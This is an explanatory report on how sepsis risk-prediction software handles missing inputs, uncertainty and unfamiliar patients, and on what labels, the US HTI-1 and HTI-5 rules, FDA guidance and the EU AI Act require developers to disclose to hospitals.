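### A missing lactate result

The German *S3 guideline on sepsis*, updated in 2025, strongly recommends measuring lactate in adults with suspected sepsis, although it rates the evidence on diagnostic accuracy as very low quality. In *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis*, however, lactate was unavailable for 32.9% of sepsis admissions in 2018 and 50.4% in 2025. Some of those patients may have been tested without the result reaching the dataset.

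Suppose the ward sepsis score normally uses lactate, but nobody has measured it for a patient. The software can use the patient's other data to estimate how likely each lactate level is, and calculate the risk at each level.

| Lactate (invented figures) | Probability | Risk of sepsis | Probability × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 6% | 4.80% |
| Raised | 0.15 | 17% | 2.55% |
| Very high | 0.05 | 33% | 1.65% |
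| Average | | | 9.00% |

If the software fills in a normal value, the screen shows 6%, which is a third too low. The average of 9% is the best single estimate, but it is still below the 15% alert threshold. Measuring lactate would change the patient's score to either 6% or well above 9%, with a one in five chance of crossing the threshold.

The most useful message is therefore a recommendation to measure lactate. If the nurse saw only that an input was missing, they would have to work out whether the gap matters. Showing that the score is 9% and could range from 6% to 33% would be more informative, but the nurse would still have to work out what to do.

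Whether every such patient should have the test depends on how much of a burden it is. Testing 1,000 of them would produce 200 alerts, 42 for patients who develop sepsis and 158 false alarms. A threshold of 15% implies that catching one case is worth about 5.7 false alarms, so catching 42 is worth 238. Subtracting the 158 leaves a gain equal to avoiding 80 false alarms per 1,000 tests. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the burden of each test is less than about a twelfth of that of a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when staff are already taking blood, but harder if the patient needs a separate needle.

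The probabilities in the table must describe patients who have not had a lactate test. Patients with a result are likely to be sicker, because doctors tend to order the test when they are worried, so probabilities taken from them would overstate the chance of a high result. A normal result would not rule out sepsis, and the invented patient's risk would still be 6%. Lactate has a sensitivity of only 66% to 83%, according to the German guideline.

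When several inputs are missing, there are too many combinations to list in a small table, so the software can draw a set of plausible values at random, calculate the risk, and repeat. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, used five draws for each missing value and suggests reporting the range of risks with their average.

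### SepsisLab

In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a prototype they built to turn this kind of calculation into advice about tests. They first interviewed six clinicians at one hospital that used Epic's sepsis model, all of whom had come to ignore it. The clinicians said alerts often arrived after treatment had started and did not help them decide what to do next. One doctor wanted help with "knowing what to order and when".

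The prototype, SepsisLab, predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws it as a line with a shaded band around it. To get the band, the software repeatedly samples plausible values for the missing inputs and measures how widely the predicted risks spread. For each missing test, it then tries 500 possible results and calculates how much spread would remain on average. The screen lists the five tests that would reduce the spread most. Before ordering a test, a clinician can click on it to see how the line and band might change.

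For the invented patient, the three possible risks have a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If lactate is the only missing input, measuring it removes all of this spread, so lactate would come first on the list.

For a ward that acts when risk reaches 15%, it would be better to rank tests by their chance of changing the action than by how much they narrow the range of possible risks. If the three possible risks were 1%, 5% and 12%, measuring lactate would still remove a lot of uncertainty, but no result would take the patient over the threshold.

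SepsisLab's rule for when to suggest tests has a similar weakness. The software suggests them when the entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is above a set level. Entropy depends only on the predicted risk p and is highest at 50%, so a patient with a 50% risk would count as maximally uncertain even with complete test results. The patient with a 9% risk and no lactate result would have less than half that entropy.

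Zhang and colleagues tested the software on past intensive care records. The AUC was 0.79 with all the laboratory results hidden, 0.89 when the software chose 9.6% of them to reveal, and 0.90 with all of them revealed.

The evidence from clinicians is much weaker. The same six people tried the prototype on ten past patients, in sessions of about 30 minutes. All of them responded well to the test suggestions, and one said that an alert to repeat a lactate would be helpful. Others worried about the model's reliability or about getting too much information at once. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and the participants were judging a design based on their own requests. Their responses are a good reason to try such a display on a ward, but they do not yet show that it benefits patients.

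### Intervals for an individual's risk

A prediction can be uncertain even when every input is present. If the developer had built the model on a different sample of patients, the weights would have come out differently, and so would this patient's risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers should measure this variation for individuals. One method, bootstrapping, works with almost any type of model:

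1. Draw a random sample from the development records, of the same size as the original, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
2. Build the model again on this sample, including any step that selects the inputs.
3. Use the new model to calculate the patient's risk.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the risks.

Riley and colleagues examined the uncertainty in individual predictions from two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of the same patients. The model built on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the estimate was compatible with anything from a low risk to a very high one. People with rare combinations of characteristics tend to have wider intervals,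 because the development data include few patients like them.

The interval matters most when it crosses the threshold for action. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the distribution falls on each side. If 60% falls below the threshold and 40% above, that split may be a reason to seek more information before acting.

Accounting for uncertainty can also change the estimate itself. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted formula gives him 5.1%, but the average across the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so the recommendation changes from biopsy to no biopsy. The figures are so close, though, that asking for more information would be reasonable in either case.

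An uncertainty interval needs a label that explains its cause. A range of 6% to 33% might come from a missing lactate result, which the nurse can fix with a blood test, or from a small development sample, which only the developer can fix.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a range of risks. For sepsis, the set can contain "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both, and occasionally it is empty because neither outcome fits. The developer decides how extreme a score must be for the software to rule out an outcome, using patients with known outcomes whose records were not used to build the model.

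Suppose the developer of the ward sepsis score sets aside 99 patients who developed sepsis and wants the set to include "sepsis" for at least 90% of such patients (90% coverage). The developer ranks the 99 from highest to lowest predicted risk and takes the 90th, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that patient's risk was 4%, the software rules out sepsis only in new patients whose risk is below 4%. The same procedure in patients without sepsis might give an upper limit of 16%. These figures are invented.

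| Predicted risk (invented figures) | Outcomes in the set |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | No sepsis |
| 4% to 16% | Sepsis or no sepsis |
| Above 16% | Sepsis |

A patient with a score of 9% would get both outcomes, so clinicians cannot settle the question from the score. Telling them this is more honest than presenting the lack of an alert as good news.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes. But the guarantee depends on new patients coming from the same population as those the developer set aside. It can fail after a change such as the arrival of COVID-19, or when a hospital buys a model calibrated elsewhere.

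The guarantee is also an average over many patients. In the simplest version, the developer calibrates everyone together and promises only that the set contains the true outcome for 90% of all patients. On the invented ward, software that always answered "no sepsis" would be right for 950 of 1,000 patients, which exceeds the target, but it would miss all 50 cases of sepsis. Calibrating separately by outcome, as in the table, prevents this. It does not guarantee 90% coverage for patients with sepsis who are on dialysis, unless the developer also calibrates separately for them and has enough cases.

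Coverage of 90% also does not mean that a set containing only "sepsis" is right 90% of the time. Sepsis is uncommon, so most patients above 16% may still not have it. Showing "90% confidence" beside "sepsis" on a screen would encourage this mistake.

### Recognising patients unlike those in the training data

Software can also check whether a patient's data resemble the model's training data. COMPOSER, described by Shashikumar and colleagues, does this with a version of conformal prediction that tests the inputs rather than the possible outcomes. A neural network first condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers. The software then compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. The developers chose these patients partly because their data were fairly complete and the predictions for them were accurate.

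For each set, COMPOSER calculates the share of reference patients who are at least as unusual as the new one. If this share is above 5% for either set, it gives the patient a score. Otherwise it reports the result as "indeterminate". For example, a patient gets no score if only 3% of the sepsis set and 1% of the other set are at least as unusual. The 5% limit concerns how unusual the inputs are, so it does not mean that 95% of the remaining predictions are correct.

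*Toward Clinically Useful AI* describes another check that needs only summary statistics from the original training data, so it can be applied to existing risk scores. The researchers use these statistics to build a second model and compare its predictions with the original score's. A large disagreement suggests that the training data contained few patients like the one being assessed. They tested the method on GRACE, a score that estimates the risk of death after a heart attack. GRACE did little better than guessing for the 1% of patients with the greatest disagreement, but performed as usual for the rest. A warning about that 1% would be useful to a doctor deciding on an invasive treatment.

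A prediction can be right even when its inputs are unusual. A patient with an extremely high lactate and very low blood pressure may resemble few others in the training data, but is obviously in danger. Software that withholds a score for unusual inputs should therefore still alert clinicians in other ways, such as through a simple rule for dangerous vital signs.

### When the software withholds a score

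Some clinicians would prefer no prediction to an uncertain one. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*. The clinicians suggested reporting results only when the model is very certain, and many worried about adding to alarm fatigue.

Clinicians may mistake a withheld score for a low one. On a ward list that shows an icon only for high-risk patients, both would appear as a blank space. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that one with many missing results could come with advice to order tests. A patient with complete but unfamiliar data would need a different message, because more blood tests might not help.

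Withholding scores can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the ward sepsis score would catch 33 of the 50 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients if it scored everyone, a sensitivity of 66% (invented figures). If it withholds scores from 150 patients, including 10 who develop sepsis, it might catch 29 of the remaining 40 cases. Its reported sensitivity would rise to 73%, even though it catches four fewer patients. An evaluation should count the patients without a score and report what happened to them.

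COMPOSER's developers did report how often the model withheld predictions. In emergency departments, it withheld between 13.6% and 16.1% of its hourly predictions for patients without sepsis, and between 6.5% and 9.9% in the hours before sepsis. The rates in intensive care were higher, at up to 27.8% and 13.9% respectively. However, few patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld in the hours before it began, with a median of 1.1% across the study's six patient groups. COMPOSER was not designed for general wards, where sparser data might cause it to withhold more predictions.

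At a second hospital, COMPOSER produced fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network: 78% fewer in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care. The two models also differed in other ways, such as how they handled old results, so withholding scores may account for only part of the reduction.

### Evaluations in clinical use

COMPOSER has the best evidence from real care. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who came to two emergency departments before COMPOSER's introduction with 1,152 who came afterwards. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from the earlier trend, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5).

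This is encouraging, but the study was not randomised, and the hospitals trained their staff and gave them feedback as part of the launch. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The study compared care with and without COMPOSER, so it cannot show whether the "indeterminate" result helped anyone.

A 2025 evaluation tested a version of COMPOSER that responds to uncertainty differently, by looking for more information in the clinical notes. Shashikumar and colleagues had added this search to the software. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the software sends an alert only if the search puts sepsis among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

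In live use, the search reduced false alarms from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient-hour, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean a false alarm roughly every six hours instead of every hour and a half. The trial lasted six weeks and measured the accuracy of the alerts, not what clinicians did with them or how patients fared. It suggests that consulting another source can be better than only reporting uncertainty, if the hospital has one the model has not used.

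### A narrow interval around a wrong estimate

None of these methods can detect an unrecorded variable. The patient on a beta blocker has a score of 9% but a true risk of 18%. Even if every input were present and recent, bootstrapping could give an interval from 8% to 10% (an invented range), well below the true risk.

More training data would make the interval narrower without moving it towards 18%, because 9% is the correct average for patients with these inputs. Checks for unusual patients would not flag this patient, because fast breathing, a raised white cell count and a normal pulse are a common combination. A second model built from the same data would give a similar estimate. Conformal prediction could meet its 90% coverage target across all patients while falling far short of it for those on beta blockers, and the developer could not calibrate separately for them without knowing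 which patients took the drugs.

Intervals can also miss the true risk when the model is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients in a new dataset with an estimated risk of 20%, the interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. The researchers warn that intervals from the development data are unhelpful if the predictions are poorly calibrated. A hospital can discover poor calibration only by checking outcomes in its own patients.

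For the patient on the beta blocker, a screen that reports complete data and a risk of 8% to 10% could be more misleading than one that shows only 9%, because it gives the nurse a reason to trust the number. That screen therefore also needs the warning about medicines from the hospital's list.

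## What labels and regulations ask developers to disclose

The hospital probably can't copy the warning about medicines from the documents that come with the model, because the main model labels have no field for relevant facts that the model never receives. The labels cover a model's purpose, inputs, performance and known risks. Regulators ask for more in some respects, especially about missing inputs, but the US government is about to drop the rule that requires labels for many hospital models.

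### Model Facts

Sendak and colleagues designed the Model Facts label at Duke University, shortly after the discussion there about using a model of hospital deaths to choose patients for intensive care. The label is meant to fit on one page and is written for clinicians who make decisions with a model's help. Its structure follows the product information for food, drugs and devices. It lists the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates risk, its test results, directions for use, and warnings.

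The worked example is a label for a sepsis model. It warns against using the model in settings where no one has evaluated it, using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and letting it assign treatment automatically. A nurse could follow all four warnings without knowing any statistics. However, they set limits on the model's use and don't describe how the score errs within those limits. For example, none of them rules out using the model for a patient on a general ward who takes a beta blocker and may be developing sepsis for the first time.

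Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own label for a model, just as hospitals keep local data on which antibiotics work. The second Epic sepsis model is a good argument for this, because hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Sendak and colleagues also propose that a committee like those that oversee medicines should approve both the model and its label.

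They offered the design as a starting point that needed rigorous testing. Several randomised trials had already tested one of their examples, the Drug Facts box, which summarises a medicine's benefits and harms.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) later enlarged the label to satisfy HTI-1, a US rule on health record software. DIHI's *Model Facts* template has about 50 fields and a performance table with 36 cells, so a completed copy will be hard to keep to one page. The warnings now have six fields: risks, inappropriate settings, clinical rationale, inappropriate decision support, generalizability, and when to stop using the model.

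The performance table has a row for each kind of test, including tests on the hospital's own past patients, on its new patients and at other hospitals, so an empty row shows the buyer which test nobody has done. The table also includes the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 60%, which makes models easier to compare but may not describe the alerts that staff receive. For example, the ward sepsis score catches 66% of cases at its alert threshold (an invented figure). Lowering its sensitivity to 60% would require a higher threshold, where a larger share of alerts would probably be correct. The label would then overstate how often alerts on the ward are correct.

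### The CHAI card and TRIPOD+AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, publishes a similar label. CHAI's draft *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has fields for "Known risks and limitations", "Known biases or ethical considerations" and "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases". It groups test results under usefulness, fairness and safety. Developers must accompany each result with an interpretation, a description of the test data and a justification of the method. These explanations should help a committee that has no statistician.

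Developers only have to list known limitations on the card, so a developer who has never tested a sepsis model on dialysis patients can truthfully leave them out. A more careful developer who tests the model on these patients and finds a problem has to report it, and may end up with a worse-looking card. A hospital can reduce this problem by asking which groups the developer tested the model on and how many patients with the outcome each group contained.

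TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items for researchers who publish studies of prediction models. Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in 2024 to replace the 2015 TRIPOD list. Researchers who follow it define every predictor, including how and when staff measured it, explain how they chose the initial predictors, and describe any treatments patients received. They also explain how users should handle poor-quality or unavailable input data, an item that none of the three labels includes.

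Researchers write TRIPOD+AI reports for journals, so few nurses will see one. Sendak and colleagues made this objection to the 2015 list, noting that people often use models without consulting the original papers. When the hospital writes its own list of gaps, though, a good TRIPOD+AI report may be more useful than a label, because the hospital needs exact definitions of the predictors to work out what is absent.

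| What the document asks | Model Facts, 2020 | DIHI template | CHAI card | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where not to use the model | Yes, in the warnings | Yes, "Inappropriate Settings" | Yes, "Cautioned out-of-scope settings" | Indirectly, through the intended purpose and patients |
| Risks and limits | Yes, in the warnings | Yes, "Risks" | Yes, "Known risks and limitations" | Yes, as limitations of the study |
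| What to do about missing inputs | No field | No field | No field | Yes |
| Relevant facts the model never receives | No field | Only whether it uses sensitive attributes | No field | No item |

The entry for sensitive attributes is the closest to a question about unrecorded variables. If a developer answers "none", the reader learns, for example, that the model has no data on race. The question works because it names the attributes in advance, whereas an open question about limitations relies on the developer to think of them.

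Each label includes some description of the model's inputs, so an expert could work out part of what is missing. For the ward sepsis score, "age, vital signs, blood tests" would be a complete and correct entry. A pharmacist on the safety committee might notice that medicines are missing and think of beta blockers, but a nurse who has just received a score of 9% is unlikely to. To solve this, the hospital can add its own line to any of the labels, headed "Relevant facts this model does not receive", and fill it in from its interviews and chart reviews.

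### The rule that required a label

For almost two years, American law has required something close to a label for prediction models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to join some Medicare programmes, and in 2021 about 96% of hospitals said they had it.

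ONC issued the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, it required certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these as covering who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

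According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach this information in plain language "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A developer could therefore comply by putting the warnings behind a link, where a nurse answering an alert would have to look for them.

HTI-1 also called for developers to state whether a tool used certain kinds of data, including demographics, social circumstances and assessments of health status. As with the Duke template, a "no" would disclose an unrecorded variable. None of these questions covered medicines, so the developer of the ward sepsis score could have supplied every attribute without mentioning beta blockers, unless it already knew of the problem.

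In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule, HTI-5, as significantly scaled back. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still drops the source attributes, as proposed. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists them among the deletions, along with the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks.

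ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text of HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days later, on 28 December according to Nonalgorithmic. As of early December, the old requirement remains in force for a few more weeks, so a hospital that wants copies of the source attributes should save them now.

### Why ONC dropped the requirement

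In support of its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC said record developers had told it that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes during care. It also said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one.

It is plausible that clinicians at the bedside rarely open the attributes, since users of the sepsis alert that Henry and colleagues studied also rarely explored its more advanced features. But the evidence is thin. The reports of low use came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply, and ONC cited no counts of how often users had opened the attributes. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year. The lack of public evidence that people use the attributes means little if nobody has measured their use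 and published the results.

ONC's second argument was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. By December 2025 it had found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate or use AI better. One year is a short time for such benefits to appear, since a hospital may have to wait for a contract to end before it can change models. But the rule's defenders have not produced evidence of the savings.

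Developers also complained that the rule applied to electronic health record vendors but not to other firms selling similar tools. The gap was large, since the survey by Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals with predictive AI had models from companies other than their record vendor. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat similar tools alike. The gap is a weakness in HTI-1, but extending the duty to other companies would close it just as effectively as abolishing the duty.

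Finally, ONC wanted to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation, in line with a January 2025 executive order on AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule again relies on the claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It also cites compliance costs and assigns the safety of algorithms to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several changes while it was still studying the rule.

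### Objections to HTI-5

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some argued that its main readers had always been the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, rather than clinicians on shift. A committee can read the 31 attributes before it switches a model on, and later compare the developer's figures with the hospital's own.

This seems the best argument against ONC's decision, because the agency's evidence was mostly about people too busy caring for patients to read labels. ONC also said it had no evidence that administrators used them, but a committee may read a label once, during a purchase, and leave no public record of it.

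California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, answered ONC's reasons one by one in a February 2026 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office began questioning hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally could not find out how the tool worked because the supplier treated the details as confidential. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

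The letter also cites a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. CHAI later introduced its card in 36 health systems. Bonta argues that the government should improve the cards if clinicians find them hard to use.

This evidence shows that hospitals lack information and that many people want it, but not that the 31 attributes met hospitals' needs. The inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became compulsory. The CHAI respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes responsible AI, so they were likely to value transparency. Neither side has shown whether labels changed what hospitals bought or how patients fared.

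A label's other weakness is that it may be untrue. Bonta cites a settlement Texas reached in 2024 with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. A compulsory label doesn't prevent false claims, but it gives the hospital a written statement to check against its own results.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and to ask for them again with each update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital with one possible supplier may not. In the contract, a hospital can also ask for what HTI-1 left out: an exact list of inputs, how the software fills in missing values, and the number of cases behind each claim about a patient group.

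The discrimination rule that ONC now points to will not fill the gap, because it depends on which inputs a model has. According to the California letter, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The hospital would have to identify the ward sepsis score because it uses age, but leaving out medicines or patients' wishes does not trigger the duty.

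### Which decision software the FDA regulates

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance doesn't bind developers, but ignoring it carries some risk.

The law sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

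Under the last condition, whether the FDA regulates the software depends partly on disclosure. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to show the user relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted input data. It also tells them to avoid overloading the user with information, because users can't review a recommendation if too much detail hides its basis. Showing all 31 source attributes on the screen would therefore be a poor way to meet the condition.

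For the patient without a lactate result, a note that lactate is missing and that the score was calculated as if it were normal would give the nurse something to review. None of the three labels calls for such a note, because a label describes the model in general and cannot show what is missing for one patient.

The FDA covers unrecorded variables less clearly. Its examples of unknowns are problems with data that the software expects to receive, so a developer could flag every missing or corrupted input without mentioning that the score has no data on medicines. The broader condition, that clinicians be able to review a recommendation, gives a better reason to disclose this gap. A nurse who doesn't know that medicines are absent cannot properly review a recommendation that treats a normal pulse as reassuring.

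The exclusion does not cover software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The previous edition of the guidance, from 2022, included among its examples of devices software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. The developer of the ward sepsis score might argue that it predicts sepsis up to 12 hours ahead, which leaves time to review that basis. That argument would be weaker if the hospital expected nurses to respond to each alert within minutes.

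Better disclosure does not restore the exclusion for such software. The FDA objects that the user has no time to review the reasons, so adding more would not help. The developer has to meet the requirements for devices. A short warning may still improve the nurse's decision, but it cannot replace the review that the exclusion requires.

Many of the decision tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Once HTI-5 takes effect, no federal rule will require their developers to supply a label. The FDA guidance still gives those developers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation, because the tools' exemption from review depends on it.

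### What the FDA asks of device labels

Software that counts as a device has to meet stricter labelling rules. FDA regulations require prescription devices to come with information for use, including any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. These rules are older than modern AI, apply to pumps and implants as well as software, and contain no list of questions suited to prediction models.

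The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, the data the developer used to build and test it, its performance, and its known limitations. An appendix contains a sample model card. Like other FDA guidance, the document is not binding, and it covers devices that go through the agency's review.

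Under the draft, as with the CHAI card, a developer can list only the limitations it knows about. But the developer of a reviewed device has to send the FDA evidence of the device's performance, and the agency's reviewers can ask about groups or inputs that the draft label does not mention. No outsider routinely does this for a model that a hospital buys as part of its record software, so the hospital's own committee has to ask the questions.

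### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires disclosure for high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Under EU device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a commercial sepsis score would normally count as high-risk.

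Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions that are clear and relevant to the organisation using the system. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people and the input data it needs. They must also list any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which proper use, or misuse the provider could reasonably expect, may put health at risk.

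In Article 13, "foreseeable" covers more than "known". Beta blockers are well known to slow the pulse, so the developer of a sepsis score that uses pulse but not medicines could hardly call the resulting errors unforeseeable. It would have trouble defending instructions that omitted the drugs merely because it had never measured how they affect the score. The article does not mention unrecorded variables, and courts have yet to interpret it, but its wording supports a warning about such variables better than any of the labels does.

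Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

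A provider could satisfy much of Article 13 with a long manual, but Article 14 is harder to satisfy with a manual because an overseer who has to act within minutes may never open it. This is a reason to show the most important limits on the screen, although the Act does not prescribe a particular display.

The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed changes to device law that would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying to medical devices directly. Developers should check the current consolidated text before planning around a date. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires instructions for use to include warnings, precautions and the risks that remain after the manufacturer has tried to reduce them.

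### Liability for a warning given or left out

Courts have decided few cases about injuries involving clinical prediction models, so most advice on liability extends older law on drugs, devices and medical negligence. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. For prescription products, many states apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the manufacturer generally meets this duty by adequately warning the clinician, who then decides what is right for the patient.

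Suppose the developer of the ward sepsis score knows that it underestimates risk in patients on beta blockers but doesn't disclose this in any document. A patient taking a beta blocker develops sepsis after a score of 9%, and treatment comes late. The omission would help the patient's case against the developer. But the patient would probably also have to show that a warning would have changed what the staff did, which would be difficult if the staff usually ignored the score.

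If the developer did give the warning, attention would shift to the hospital and the clinician. A nurse or doctor still has to provide reasonable care, and dismissing a prominent warning could count against them. If the warning was on page 30 of a manual that only the purchasing team received, the patient could instead argue that the hospital had the information and failed to pass it on. The same argument would apply if the hospital's own audit had found the problem.

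Some software firms try to limit their liability by contract, which may leave the hospital with more of the cost. A purchase agreement that requires full disclosure should therefore also state who pays if the disclosure is wrong.

European law is changing at almost the same time as HTI-5. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will consider labelling and instructions when they decide whether a product is defective. According to the directive's introductory text, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that a model's inputs omit medicines may therefore give limited protection to a developer who could easily add them.

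Fear of liability can make disclosures worse. A lawyer may prefer to list every conceivable risk, because an omission is easier to attack in court than an excess. A nurse then has to find the one line about beta blockers among dozens that don't concern the patient. Developers can respond to the lawyer by citing the FDA's advice against information overload and the requirement that a warning be adequate. A court may doubt that a warning was adequate if no user could find it in time.

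## Writing a disclosure that a clinician can act on

A nurse looking at a score of 9% needs the one limitation that concerns this patient, not a long list that may help the developer in court. The hospital has to choose which limitations to show on the screen and word each one so that clinicians can act on it. Clinicians' accounts of what they want are a good place to start, but experiments are also needed because some well-meant warnings have not helped people or have left them worse off.

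### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto and asked them to imagine a cardiac arrest alarm for a patient they hadn't been worried about, or a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians did not expect a model to be right every time, and would accept a less accurate one if they understood why it fell short, for example because it had not used part of the patient's history. They wanted brief explanations that would help them decide on a next step, such as a test or a return to the bedside. The researchers add that highlighting a patient's age does not help if staff would do the same at any age.

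One senior clinician said that when something is on a computer, "the assumption is that somebody had already figured it out". A nurse who assumes this will not suspect that the ward's sepsis score doesn't use the drug chart, so the hospital has to tell users before they ask.

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, who also commented on three documents: a Model Card (a format that Google introduced for developers), a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD+AI checklist. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but thought none of the three was enough by itself. They wanted to know how many patients the model was trained on and which patients the developers had excluded. One clinician said that an exclusion such as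 pregnancy is easy to overlook in daily practice.

All three formats have space for limitations, but the AI experts said developers often describe them too vaguely. One explained that a developer without much clinical background can hardly judge which limitations are critical. Clinicians also had trouble with performance measures. One could work out what the AUC and similar measures meant each time, but not whether a value was good. Participants found false positives and false negatives more familiar.

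AI experts thought it safest for the software to refuse predictions outside the model's scope, but some clinicians wanted to make that decision themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. Clinicians were also divided over pop-ups, which some expected people to dismiss unread. They thought users would ignore or forget ordinary disclaimers.

The hospital's three kinds of caution setting allow a compromise. The software can withhold the score where the safety committee has chosen "do not use", such as the first hour of care without a blood count. Where the score is "known to do worse" or "not tested", the software can show it with a warning and let the clinician judge. Most age limits would fall into these two groups.

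The Dutch study was small, its volunteers were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and everyone saw the formats in the same order. It recorded preferences and did not measure whether any format led to better decisions.

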